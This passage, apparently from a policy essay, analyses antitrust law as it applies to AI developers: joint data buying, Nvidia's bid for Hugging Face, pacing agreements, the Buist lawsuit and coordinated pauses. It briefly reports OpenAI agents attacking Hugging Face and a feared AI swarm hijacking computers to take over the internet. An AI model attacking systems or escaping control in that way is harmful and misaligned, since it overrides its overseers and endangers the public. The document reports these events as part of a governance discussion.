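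In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the US Supreme Court considered a similar agreement among sugar refiners in northern California to pay the same price to beet growers, who had nobody else to sell to. The Court held that the Sherman Act protects sellers as well as consumers, so the agreement could be illegal even if it left the price of sugar unchanged. By analogy, a bare agreement among AI companies on what to pay for data would probably be illegal per se.

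Courts usually judge real joint purchasing under the rule of reason. It can save a great deal of negotiation. If a million photographers each own pictures worth $3 to a developer, nobody will negotiate a million contracts, but a standard licence offered by several developers might get the photographers paid. Under EU guidelines from 2023, joint purchasing is considered unlikely to harm competition if the buyers' combined share is at most 15% of both the purchasing market and the market in which they sell.

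The danger grows if the members account for most of the demand for a type of data and promise not to buy it separately, because a seller who rejects the joint offer then has almost no other buyers. Both conditions are fairly easy to check, so they are a better trigger for review than an estimate of the "fair" price of a photograph.

### Nvidia and the repository that its rivals use

A company can also gain influence over data by buying the site where developers share it. In September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to investors and up to about $1 billion to employees who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. The companies hope to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

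Hugging Face had more than 18 million users, who had shared at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. Clubic's *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l’IA ?* puts Hugging Face's annualised revenue at an estimated $150 million, so Nvidia's $12.9 billion price is about 86 times revenue. Clubic also reports that Nvidia has owned a minority stake since 2023 and that makers of competing chips use the platform.

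The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. The inquiry is part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the inquiry may not lead to any action.

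Nvidia's power would come from running the service that developers already use. It could not easily make the public datasets scarce, because anyone can copy them and host them elsewhere, but it could make models easier to run on its own chips, delay support for a competitor's chips, or study which rival products were becoming popular. Nobody has shown that Nvidia plans any of this, but a merger reviewer has to consider what the new owner could do and would gain from doing.

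Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has pledged that the platform will stay open to other companies' models, clouds and chips, and that users will not need Nvidia hardware. The pledge addresses outright exclusion better than subtle favouritism, because a platform can stay open and still bring its best features to competing chips a year late. If regulators made the pledge a condition of approval, they could also set deadlines for supporting rival chips, limit Nvidia's use of data about competitors and appoint someone to monitor compliance.

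### Why a $13 billion deal can be too small

US law generally requires notice of deals worth more than about $130 million, so the price alone is enough to bring a purchase of Hugging Face under the rule. The EU's main merger test instead requires the companies to have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them to have more than €250 million each in the EU. Hugging Face's estimated worldwide turnover is only about €130 million.

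An alternative test has lower thresholds but still requires at least two of the companies to have EU turnover of more than €100 million each. It also requires minimum sales in at least three member states. Hugging Face could meet this test only if more than three-quarters of its revenue came from the EU, so the deal almost certainly falls outside the turnover tests. Turnover is a poor measure of a platform that gives most of its service away, because its sales hardly reflect its importance to developers.

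In 2021 the Commission tried to reach deals below the merger thresholds through Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation, which lets member states refer deals to it. It began encouraging referrals from countries that could not review the deal themselves. It used these referrals to review the purchase of Grail, the developer of a blood test for cancer, by Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines. Grail had no revenue in the EU. The Commission blocked the purchase in 2022, but in September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept referrals from countries without the power to examine the deal under their own law.

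The ruling made national powers much more important. Several countries, including Italy, Denmark and Ireland, let their authorities call in deals below the usual thresholds. Italy's authority can do so up to six months after completion if it sees a concrete risk to competition and the companies are large enough, for example with combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion.

Italy used this power when Nvidia bought Run:ai, whose software divides work among AI chips, and referred the deal to the European Commission, which approved it in December 2024. Nvidia sued anyway, arguing that the referral rested on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers" and breached legal certainty, according to CNA's *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court*. The General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. The Run:ai purchase will stand either way, but a win for Nvidia could close the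 referral route that remained after the Illumina case.

A purchase of Hugging Face might still reach the Commission through an EU country whose ordinary merger rules cover the deal. Germany can review deals worth more than €400 million, and Austria deals worth more than €200 million, if the target is active enough there and the other conditions are met. The UK, which is outside the EU system, can review a purchase by a company with a third of a UK market and more than £350 million of UK turnover, even if the target sells very little there.

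A recent judgment would help the Commission if it did get the case. In September 2026 the General Court upheld a ban on Booking, a hotel-booking company, buying a flight-booking company. Mondaq's *EU General Court Upholds The Prohibition Of Booking/eTraveli* explains that the Commission may block a purchase in a neighbouring market that strengthens a dominant company's "ecosystem", even if the company's share of its existing market barely grows. The Commission could similarly ask whether owning Hugging Face would entrench Nvidia's position in chips. It would need evidence that developers' choice of repository affects which chips they buy.

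### The Groq licence

A company can gain much of what it wants from another company without buying it. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that designed competing chips, and hired many of its staff, including its chief executive. Clubic puts the price at $17 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* puts it at $20 billion. The licence was not exclusive, so other companies could in principle license the same designs, but Groq may be a much weaker competitor without its leading engineers.

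A non-exclusive licence does not generally require a US merger filing, however much it costs. The Justice Department can still investigate, and according to Mint, officials have explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of its AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. That would be a question about how Nvidia used its power over scarce chips after the deal, and the answer does not depend on whether the deal counted as a merger.

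In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its models. The European Commission concluded that this amounted to a merger, but it dropped the case because the countries that had referred it withdrew their requests after the Illumina ruling. The UK also treated the deal as a merger and cleared it. A review trigger that covers the transfer of a company's key staff and technology is harder to avoid than one that covers only the purchase of shares.

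### What wider review would cost start-ups

Investors in a start-up often expect to make their money by selling it. If an authority can call in the sale months after completion, under a vague test, the buyer may offer less or choose a safer target. Employees may leave while they wait for the decision. These problems affect every start-up that might be sold, including the great majority whose sale would harm nobody.

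The best-known evidence on harmful purchases comes from the drug industry. The economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer shut down a product that might have competed with its own. If AI were similar, a regulator that investigated every purchase would waste most of its effort. But a buyer can also do harm while keeping a product running, which is the main worry about Nvidia and Hugging Face.

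A price threshold would give start-ups more certainty than an open-ended power to call in deals, because both sides know the price when they sign. Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, reportedly for about $700 million, would exceed Germany's €400 million threshold, as would the Hugging Face deal. Local activity is harder to judge than price. Germany's competition authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's deal with Inflection because Inflection did not have substantial operations in Germany.

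Call-in powers would still be useful for cheaper deals, and lawmakers could make them more predictable by limiting them to very large buyers and setting a short deadline. Even without these powers, companies can't be completely certain that a deal will go unchallenged. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that national authorities can challenge a completed purchase that fell below every threshold if a dominant company abused its position by making it. In March 2026, US antitrust agencies also asked whether their current reporting thresholds were still appropriate, according to the National Law Review's *Competition Currents* (2026).

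### What is in the pool's dataset

A reviewer would have to examine what the dataset contains to judge the hypothetical pool. Suppose it contains public web pages, a licensed archive of engineering manuals and records of how the four members' customers use their chatbots. A fifth developer could collect many of the web pages itself, though not those that now block its crawler. It could get the manuals only if the licence allowed the owner to sell to others. It could not get the chatbot records anywhere else, but requiring the pool to share them would raise the most serious privacy problems.

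The reviewer could test how much each part of the data matters by training small models with and without it. If leaving out the manuals made little difference, an exclusive licence to them would be a weak reason to intervene. The result might not hold for much larger models, so the test would be better for deciding whether to investigate further than for settling the case.

The licence could harm rivals or the people who wrote the manuals, and terms that help one group may hurt the other. An exclusive licence shuts out the fifth developer, but the members may have paid the owner extra for it. If the licence is non-exclusive, the fifth developer can still buy one, but the members may have used their joint bargaining power to pay very little. The reviewer would therefore need to know whether each member could still buy data on its own. The members hold 70% of the compute suited to the largest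 runs, which suggests that they are important buyers, but their share of spending on this kind of data would be better evidence.

One member could avoid the licence by buying the archive's owner and sharing the archive with the others. If the owner had €20 million in revenue and the member paid €500 million, the deal would fall below the EU's turnover thresholds but above Germany's price threshold. A joint purchase by several members could meet the EU thresholds, because the EU would count each buyer's turnover. If the members took a permanent licence and hired the people who maintain the archive, they might not have to notify any competition authority, even though the archive's other users would probably stop getting new material.

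None of these tests would help speakers of the language missing from the dataset much. They could put together their own collection and publish it on Hugging Face, where the pool's members could download it for free but could still decide not to use it.

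## 2026: AI developers propose to act together

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slowing the development of more capable models, and one of them asked the US government for permission to discuss joint limits. A joint commitment of this kind is called a pacing agreement. The members of the hypothetical pool would have made one if they had promised to follow their cap on their own machines. A lawsuit in California concerns whether the real companies have made one.

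### Guidelines withdrawn without a replacement

From 2000 until late 2024, US companies that wanted to work with a competitor could consult guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC. The guidelines described two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration:

- The participants together had no more than 20% of each market that the collaboration might affect.
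- For joint research, at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do similar work.

Neither zone protected an agreement that was illegal per se.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, considered them outdated. The agencies objected that the guidelines risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the antitrust statutes and did not address newer technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented because the agencies had nothing to replace the guidelines with and a new administration was about to take over.

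The withdrawal made enforcement harder to predict for milder kinds of cooperation, though it did not change the law. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that AI companies could make a catastrophe less likely by testing safety jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter them from all three.

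On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into competitor collaborations. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, responded that such collaboration can help competition, especially in AI. It wanted the agencies to ask whether a project is likely to hurt consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. A shared safety test would probably meet that standard, but a joint limit on training probably would not, because it deliberately slows innovation and a standard based on consumer welfare gives little weight to bystanders whom the limit might protect.

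### A restricted model and shared warnings

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could repair their own systems first. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which build competing models. In ProMarket, Madhavi Singh described the programme as an exclusive consortium that could break antitrust law, and called for regulators to make sure it did not become a front for an illegal cartel.

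The seriousness of this danger depends on who chose the partners. If Anthropic chose them alone, an excluded software company would have a weak claim, because US law gives a single company wide freedom to refuse customers. If existing partners could keep out their own competitors, Glasswing would look more like the Associated Press. Exclusion could also hurt people who have never dealt with Anthropic, such as patients whose hospital uses software that nobody has checked with Mythos. But wider access would make the tool available to more attackers. Published admission criteria would help a reviewer tell whether a rule serves security or commercial interests.

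US developers have also shared information about Chinese companies that copy their models by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The legal risk depends on what they share. Sharing descriptions of suspicious request patterns helps each company protect itself and reveals little about its competitors' plans. Exchanging price lists or release dates would be much riskier.

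It would also be risky for the companies to agree to cut off every suspect. A start-up that one developer wrongly identified as a copier could then lose access to all the leading models at once, with nobody outside the group to hear its appeal. If each company made its own decision after seeing the evidence, the start-up might still get access from another one.

### From a conditional offer to a three-step plan

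Anthropic raised the possibility of a joint slowdown in June, when its research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. No other company had accepted this offer.

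In a letter signed that summer, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

After hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and suspended work on its next model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI took these steps without a promise from any competitor.

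On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that such individual efforts were not enough. Since the summer, Amodei wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Slowing down might buy an extra year or two to make models safer. The plan has three steps:

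1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

The second step raises most of the antitrust questions. Holland & Knight describe one form it could take, a checkpoint. For instance, if a model could reliably exploit software flaws without human help, its developer would have to pass certain safety tests before continuing. Amodei also suggested limits on the compute used for training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

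A joint limit on training compute would resemble an extended version of the pool's cap. It would be fairly easy to define but, like the legal thresholds, would restrain developers less as they learned to do more with the same number of operations. Amodei conceded that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. A limit on AI's role in research would address the acceleration more directly but would be harder to check, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor can look from outside like one answering customers' questions.

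Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks on these limits, or at least enable them by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. His essay also called regulating all US frontier companies the most effective way to set the pace, since regulation would bind companies unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes that passage but argues that heavy regulation would crush newcomers and leave Anthropic with less competition.

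### What the other chief executives endorsed

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and said that OpenAI would adopt evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. Evan Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that all three endorsed "variations" of the proposal.

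A reviewer would need to know which activities a company had offered to slow. If the companies withheld new models from customers but kept using them for research, customers would go without better products while recursive self-improvement continued. That might reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would not address Amodei's first concern.

Two days after the essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

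Critics objected to letting the companies set their own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down together. Amodei partly acknowledged this by presenting it as an attraction of coordination that developers could work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The companies' concern about safety may still be sincere, but this commercial interest makes their sincerity a poor substitute for review.

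### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less than it would be under competition. They ask for triple damages and an order against the agreement.

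The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent.

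A court can infer an agreement without a signed contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients and demanding restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor took part in the plan knowing that the others had received the same invitation.

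The plaintiffs' evidence that anyone took part in a slowdown is weaker. Neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed Amodei's plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman said OpenAI could begin "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption, which could mean safety testing rather than a limit on development. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it concerns actual joint work, but they would still have to show that the work included a promise to slow down.

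The plaintiffs must also address innocent explanations. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. A developer frightened by the July incident had its own reason to be more careful. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports an allegation that coordination began in July, when the leading laboratories signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The same words appear in the employees' letter. If the allegation refers to that letter, it is weak evidence of an agreement between their employers.

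The plaintiffs will also have difficulty proving damages. They sued six days after the essay came out, when they could hardly point to a product that would otherwise have appeared. An injunction may be easier to get because it requires only a threatened injury.

Although the plaintiffs want damages for slower progress, they accept that AI development needs to slow for safety. They call the companies' cooperation a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint. Their position is legally coherent because each company may legally slow down on its own. But if all four companies made that choice separately, subscribers would lose the same features and have no antitrust claim. The case therefore depends on how the companies decided, and a ruling for either side would not settle whether slowing down was good for the public.

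SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked an arbitration agreement. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton's (2026) *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November. The ruling does not decide whether the companies had an agreement with one another or whether it would be legal.

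The FTC would have an easier case if the executives only invited one another to slow down. It can challenge an unaccepted invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition under the FTC Act, which private plaintiffs cannot enforce. In 2010 it used this power against U-Haul, a truck rental company, partly because the company's chairman had suggested higher prices on a public call with investors. Applying the U-Haul precedent to a safety proposal would extend it considerably.

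### A joint promise without a speed limit

On 29 September, eleven days after the lawsuit, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

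The accord does not limit compute or the pace of development, so it is much less likely than a pacing agreement to count as restricting output. But regular meetings between competitors carry some risk. Nvidia sells chips to the other signatories, and a discussion about safe computing practices could turn into one about who should get more chips.

The president's signature does not provide antitrust immunity, just as encouragement from federal officials did not provide it to the oil companies in 1940. The accord also does not put a public official in charge of the standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Trump called the promises morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

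### Anthropic slows down alone

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved the discussion towards legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives details of the last two. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. The government could block the training or use of a model if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

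The effect of a waiting period depends on how quickly one generation of models follows another. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build a model, which then helps build the next. Without a wait, the developer could complete about three generations a year. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days, or about 1.7 generations a year. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which would allow about 2.7 generations a year under these assumptions.

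Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It made this decision unilaterally, as OpenAI did when it paused after the July incident. Publicly explaining its reasons helps each company show that it acted alone. If companies began making such announcements in close succession, plaintiffs would probably argue that they were signals to competitors.

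Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. The complaint matters for any exemption because a waiting period is useful only if developers can find and fix serious problems during it. A reviewer should ask what a company did with the extra time.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a different limit, on the share of compute that a company uses to make models more capable. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one example, a company reduces the share it uses for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and increases the share it uses to serve customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence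 explosion" (a very rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year.

This design would partly answer the accusation that companies were restricting output, since customers could use existing models more. But if the companies adopted the cap together, they would still compete less to build better models. Publishing the figures is less risky than agreeing on a cap, and it would give outsiders information that training thresholds do not provide.

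The table shows how little the public evidence contains in the way of joint limits.

| 2026 | What happened | Joint commitment | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations | Depends on the partners' role | Limited access to one model |
| June | Anthropic offered to slow down if others verifiably did | None | None yet |
| After the July incident | OpenAI paused some training | None | Slowed OpenAI |
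| 12 September | Executives supported pacing | Disputed in *Buist* | No common limit in their public replies |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House Accord | Yes | Safety controls but no speed limit |
| November | Anthropic postponed pretraining | None | Slowed Anthropic |

### The safer the pause, the greater the legal risk

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how a failed safety test could trigger a pause, so that companies do not have to slow everything they build. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

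Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Felstead's analysis ranks the first three by antitrust risk and treats a legal mandate as the cleanest solution.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | It decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Shared auditor | Its contract with the auditor requires it | Intermediate |
| Collective agreement | It has promised the other developers | High |
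| Legal requirement | The law requires it | Largely removed |

Suppose three developers each sign a contract with the same auditor but not with each other. If one developer's model fails, the auditor tells the other two to stop work on similar models, even if theirs have passed every test. Felstead considers this arrangement more defensible than a direct agreement among developers, but one company's failure still suppresses the others' output. A court could conclude that the three companies had made a single agreement through the auditor.

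A voluntary pause is legally safe, but each company has reason to fear that the others will continue. To overcome that fear, the companies need firm commitments, notice of failures, ways to verify compliance and consequences for breaking the rules. Felstead points out that these same features prove the existence and terms of an agreement between competitors.

Those details could still help if a court applied the rule of reason. An agreement that stops only models that have failed a published test is narrower than a promise to train nothing above a certain size. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause, because the risks may be catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers is a serious obstacle. Even a company that expected to win would also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages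 and suits by state attorneys general.

Holland & Knight suggests a less risky form of cooperation, in which competitors invest jointly in safety research but each sets its own timetable. That could produce better tests and safeguards, but it would do less to reduce the commercial pressure to release a model before the tests are finished.

### Permission to talk or a duty to slow down

The proposals to make cooperation lawful differ in how much outside review they involve. Some were made for AI, while the market-share zones and existing procedures for government-run talks apply to it by analogy.

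| Condition | Who reviews | What starts the review | Does harm to non-customers count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow waiver | Whoever the waiver names, possibly nobody | Conduct outside its terms, unless it requires prior approval | Only if its terms say so |
| Agency guidance | The companies' lawyers, then the FTC or Justice Department | An agency's decision to investigate | Mostly not |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department | A request from the companies | Mostly not |
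| Market-share safe harbour | Nobody below the line, and the agencies above it | A combined share above the limit | No |
| Government-run talks | Officials who chair the talks and approve the result | The government's decision to hold them | Yes, if public safety is their purpose |
| Statutory limit | The agency that enforces it | A capability or size threshold in the law | Yes, if the law protects the public |

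Amodei's narrow waiver would cover conversations and might not require an official to attend them. Congress would probably have to grant it. The Justice Department can promise not to prosecute, but that would not stop the plaintiffs in *Buist* or a state attorney general.

In 2015, the US Congress allowed companies to exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, but it did not protect boycotts, price-fixing or exchanges about future competitive plans. Similar wording could protect a warning about a dangerous AI model. It would not protect a discussion of when each company plans to train its next model, which is much closer to what Amodei wants. A waiver that covered talks about the pace of development would have to protect information that competitors usually have to keep to themselves under antitrust law.

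PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Their worry is reasonable, because a newcomer cannot easily object to a rule that its competitors are discussing in private. Requiring participants to publish minutes, with dangerous technical details removed, would reduce the problem but could make them less candid.

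New agency guidance could come sooner than a statute. Felstead wants the agencies to explain when they would judge a safety-based pause under the rule of reason. That would answer Ferguson's complaint that companies had lost the old guidelines and received no replacement. However, guidance does not bind judges, so it would reassure companies more about joint testing, where the law is already fairly favourable, than about a pacing agreement.

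Companies can describe a particular plan to the Justice Department, which states in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2020 the department told six drug companies that it would not challenge their exchange of information about manufacturing capacity for Covid-19 antibody treatments. That plan was meant to increase supply, whereas a pacing agreement would reduce it. Private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the department's answer.

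A market-share safe harbour is easy to apply but badly suited to pacing. A slowdown is more effective if nearly all leading developers join, but each additional developer makes the group more likely to exceed the market-share limit. The 2000 guidelines' test for joint research has the same defect. If only five developers could do a certain kind of frontier research, two could work together because three independent efforts would remain, but a project with four of them would fail the test because only one would remain. Khan and Kanter's objection to safe harbours also has some merit here, since two companies with modest market shares could still agree to suppress an important safety feature.

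Government-run talks would involve a public official from the start. The Defense Production Act has a procedure for this, which the government used in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. If officials find a threat to national defence, companies can make a voluntary agreement at meetings that a federal official chairs, and the government keeps a full transcript. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits.

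This procedure has two advantages over a private conversation with a waiver. The companies have to explain their plan to someone who does not compete with them, and the official can consider risks to people who buy nothing from them. But the agreement would have to serve a purpose related to national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. A limit meant to prevent attacks on power grids would qualify more easily than one meant to give workers time to adapt to AI.

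A statutory limit gives the strongest protection, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind a company that refused to cooperate, and outsiders could comment before the law passed. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Congress would have to define dangerous capabilities and decide how often to update the thresholds. The American Conservative's objection about newcomers would still apply, although a law could exempt smaller developers unless their models failed the same safety tests.

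### The pool's members ask for permission

If the four members asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, they would have to disclose any promise to apply the cap to their own machines. The department could accept the cap on the shared cluster as a way to divide the cluster's capacity but object to the promise about the members' own machines. The fifth developer could still sue over its exclusion, and subscribers over slower improvements.

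A market-share safe harbour of 20% would not protect members with 70% of the compute suited to the largest runs. A waiver for safety conversations would let the four compare accident reports and discuss which kinds of training are dangerous, but each would then have to choose its own limit. If all four announced a limit of 1.3×10^26 operations in the same week, a court might well suspect that they had agreed on it.

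The official chairing government-run talks could invite the fifth developer and ask why the members had chosen that limit. If developers had already trained much larger models without serious accidents, the members would need a good explanation for it.

The members might do better to replace the cap with a pause that starts when a model fails an agreed test. That would stop small dangerous models without holding up large harmless ones. The official would need to approve the test and hear appeals, because a test the members wrote alone could fail every new technique the fifth developer used. If Congress put the test into a statute, the fifth developer would have to take it too, even if it had stayed away from the talks.

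## Ways to represent a dispersed public, from the 1970s to 2026

A review can start when developers ask a reviewer for permission to cooperate. If they don't ask, it often starts only when somebody complains, and the law limits who may do that. In the United States, a person who pays for a chatbot may be able to sue over an agreement to slow AI development, but someone who buys nothing probably can't use antitrust law against an agreement to skip safety tests, even though they could die in an AI accident.

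### Why subscribers can sue and bystanders usually can't

Brunswick made bowling equipment, sold it on credit, and took over more than 200 bowling centres whose owners had fallen behind on payments. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, which ran competing centres, sued, arguing that some of those centres would otherwise have closed and their customers would have come to Pueblo. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the US Supreme Court rejected the claim because Pueblo was complaining that competition had continued. A plaintiff must show "antitrust injury", a loss of the kind that antitrust law exists to prevent and that results from what makes the defendant's conduct illegal.

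The loss must also be direct enough. In *Associated General Contractors* (1983), a carpenters' union alleged that a builders' association had pushed customers towards non-union firms. The Court held that the union could not sue for damages. The union was neither a customer nor a competitor in the market it described, its losses were indirect and hard to calculate, and the builders who had lost the work could bring their own case.

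Subscribers are in a better position. In *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979), the Court held that a consumer who pays too much has lost "property" and can claim triple damages. The plaintiffs in *Buist* pay the defendants directly and say they are getting less for their money. People who use a model only through another company's app have a weaker claim, because federal law generally denies damages to anyone who bought through an intermediary.

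In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading US car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial. Farmers then sued, saying smog had damaged their crops. A federal appeals court held in 1973 that they could not recover antitrust damages because they took no part in the market where the car makers had allegedly suppressed competition. By analogy, people hurt by an agreement among AI developers to skip a safety test would have the same difficulty recovering antitrust damages, though they could still sue for negligence after an accident.

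A bystander might instead sue the government for failing to act, but federal courts hear only plaintiffs with "standing". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), environmental groups wanted US agencies to consider endangered species when funding projects abroad. Two members had visited habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return, but had no definite plans. The Supreme Court held that standing requires a concrete and personal injury, either actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Wanting the government to obey the law was not enough, even though Congress had said any person could sue.

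The voters in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) had a more specific complaint. They wanted a lobbying group to disclose its donors and spending, but the Federal Election Commission had decided that the group did not have to. The Supreme Court let the voters sue, 6–3, because they lacked information that, on their reading, a statute entitled them to. It did not matter that millions of other voters lacked it too.

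A legislature that wanted to let ordinary people challenge a secret agreement about compute could give them a right to a particular document, such as the text of the agreement. Courts would be more likely to allow suits based on that right than suits based on a general right to sue over AI risk. They might still reject them, because the Supreme Court said in a 2021 case about credit reports that missing information must have some further harmful consequence.

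### A public office for electricity customers

Another solution is to pay somebody to complain on the public's behalf. When a US electricity company wants to raise its prices, it usually has to persuade a state commission, and it sends lawyers, accountants and engineers to do so. A household with a few dollars a month at stake will not hire its own, for the reasons Olson gave. Many states therefore created consumer advocates in the 1970s and early 1980s. An advocate's staff can demand the company's documents, question its witnesses, propose a lower price and appeal to a court without first finding an injured customer.

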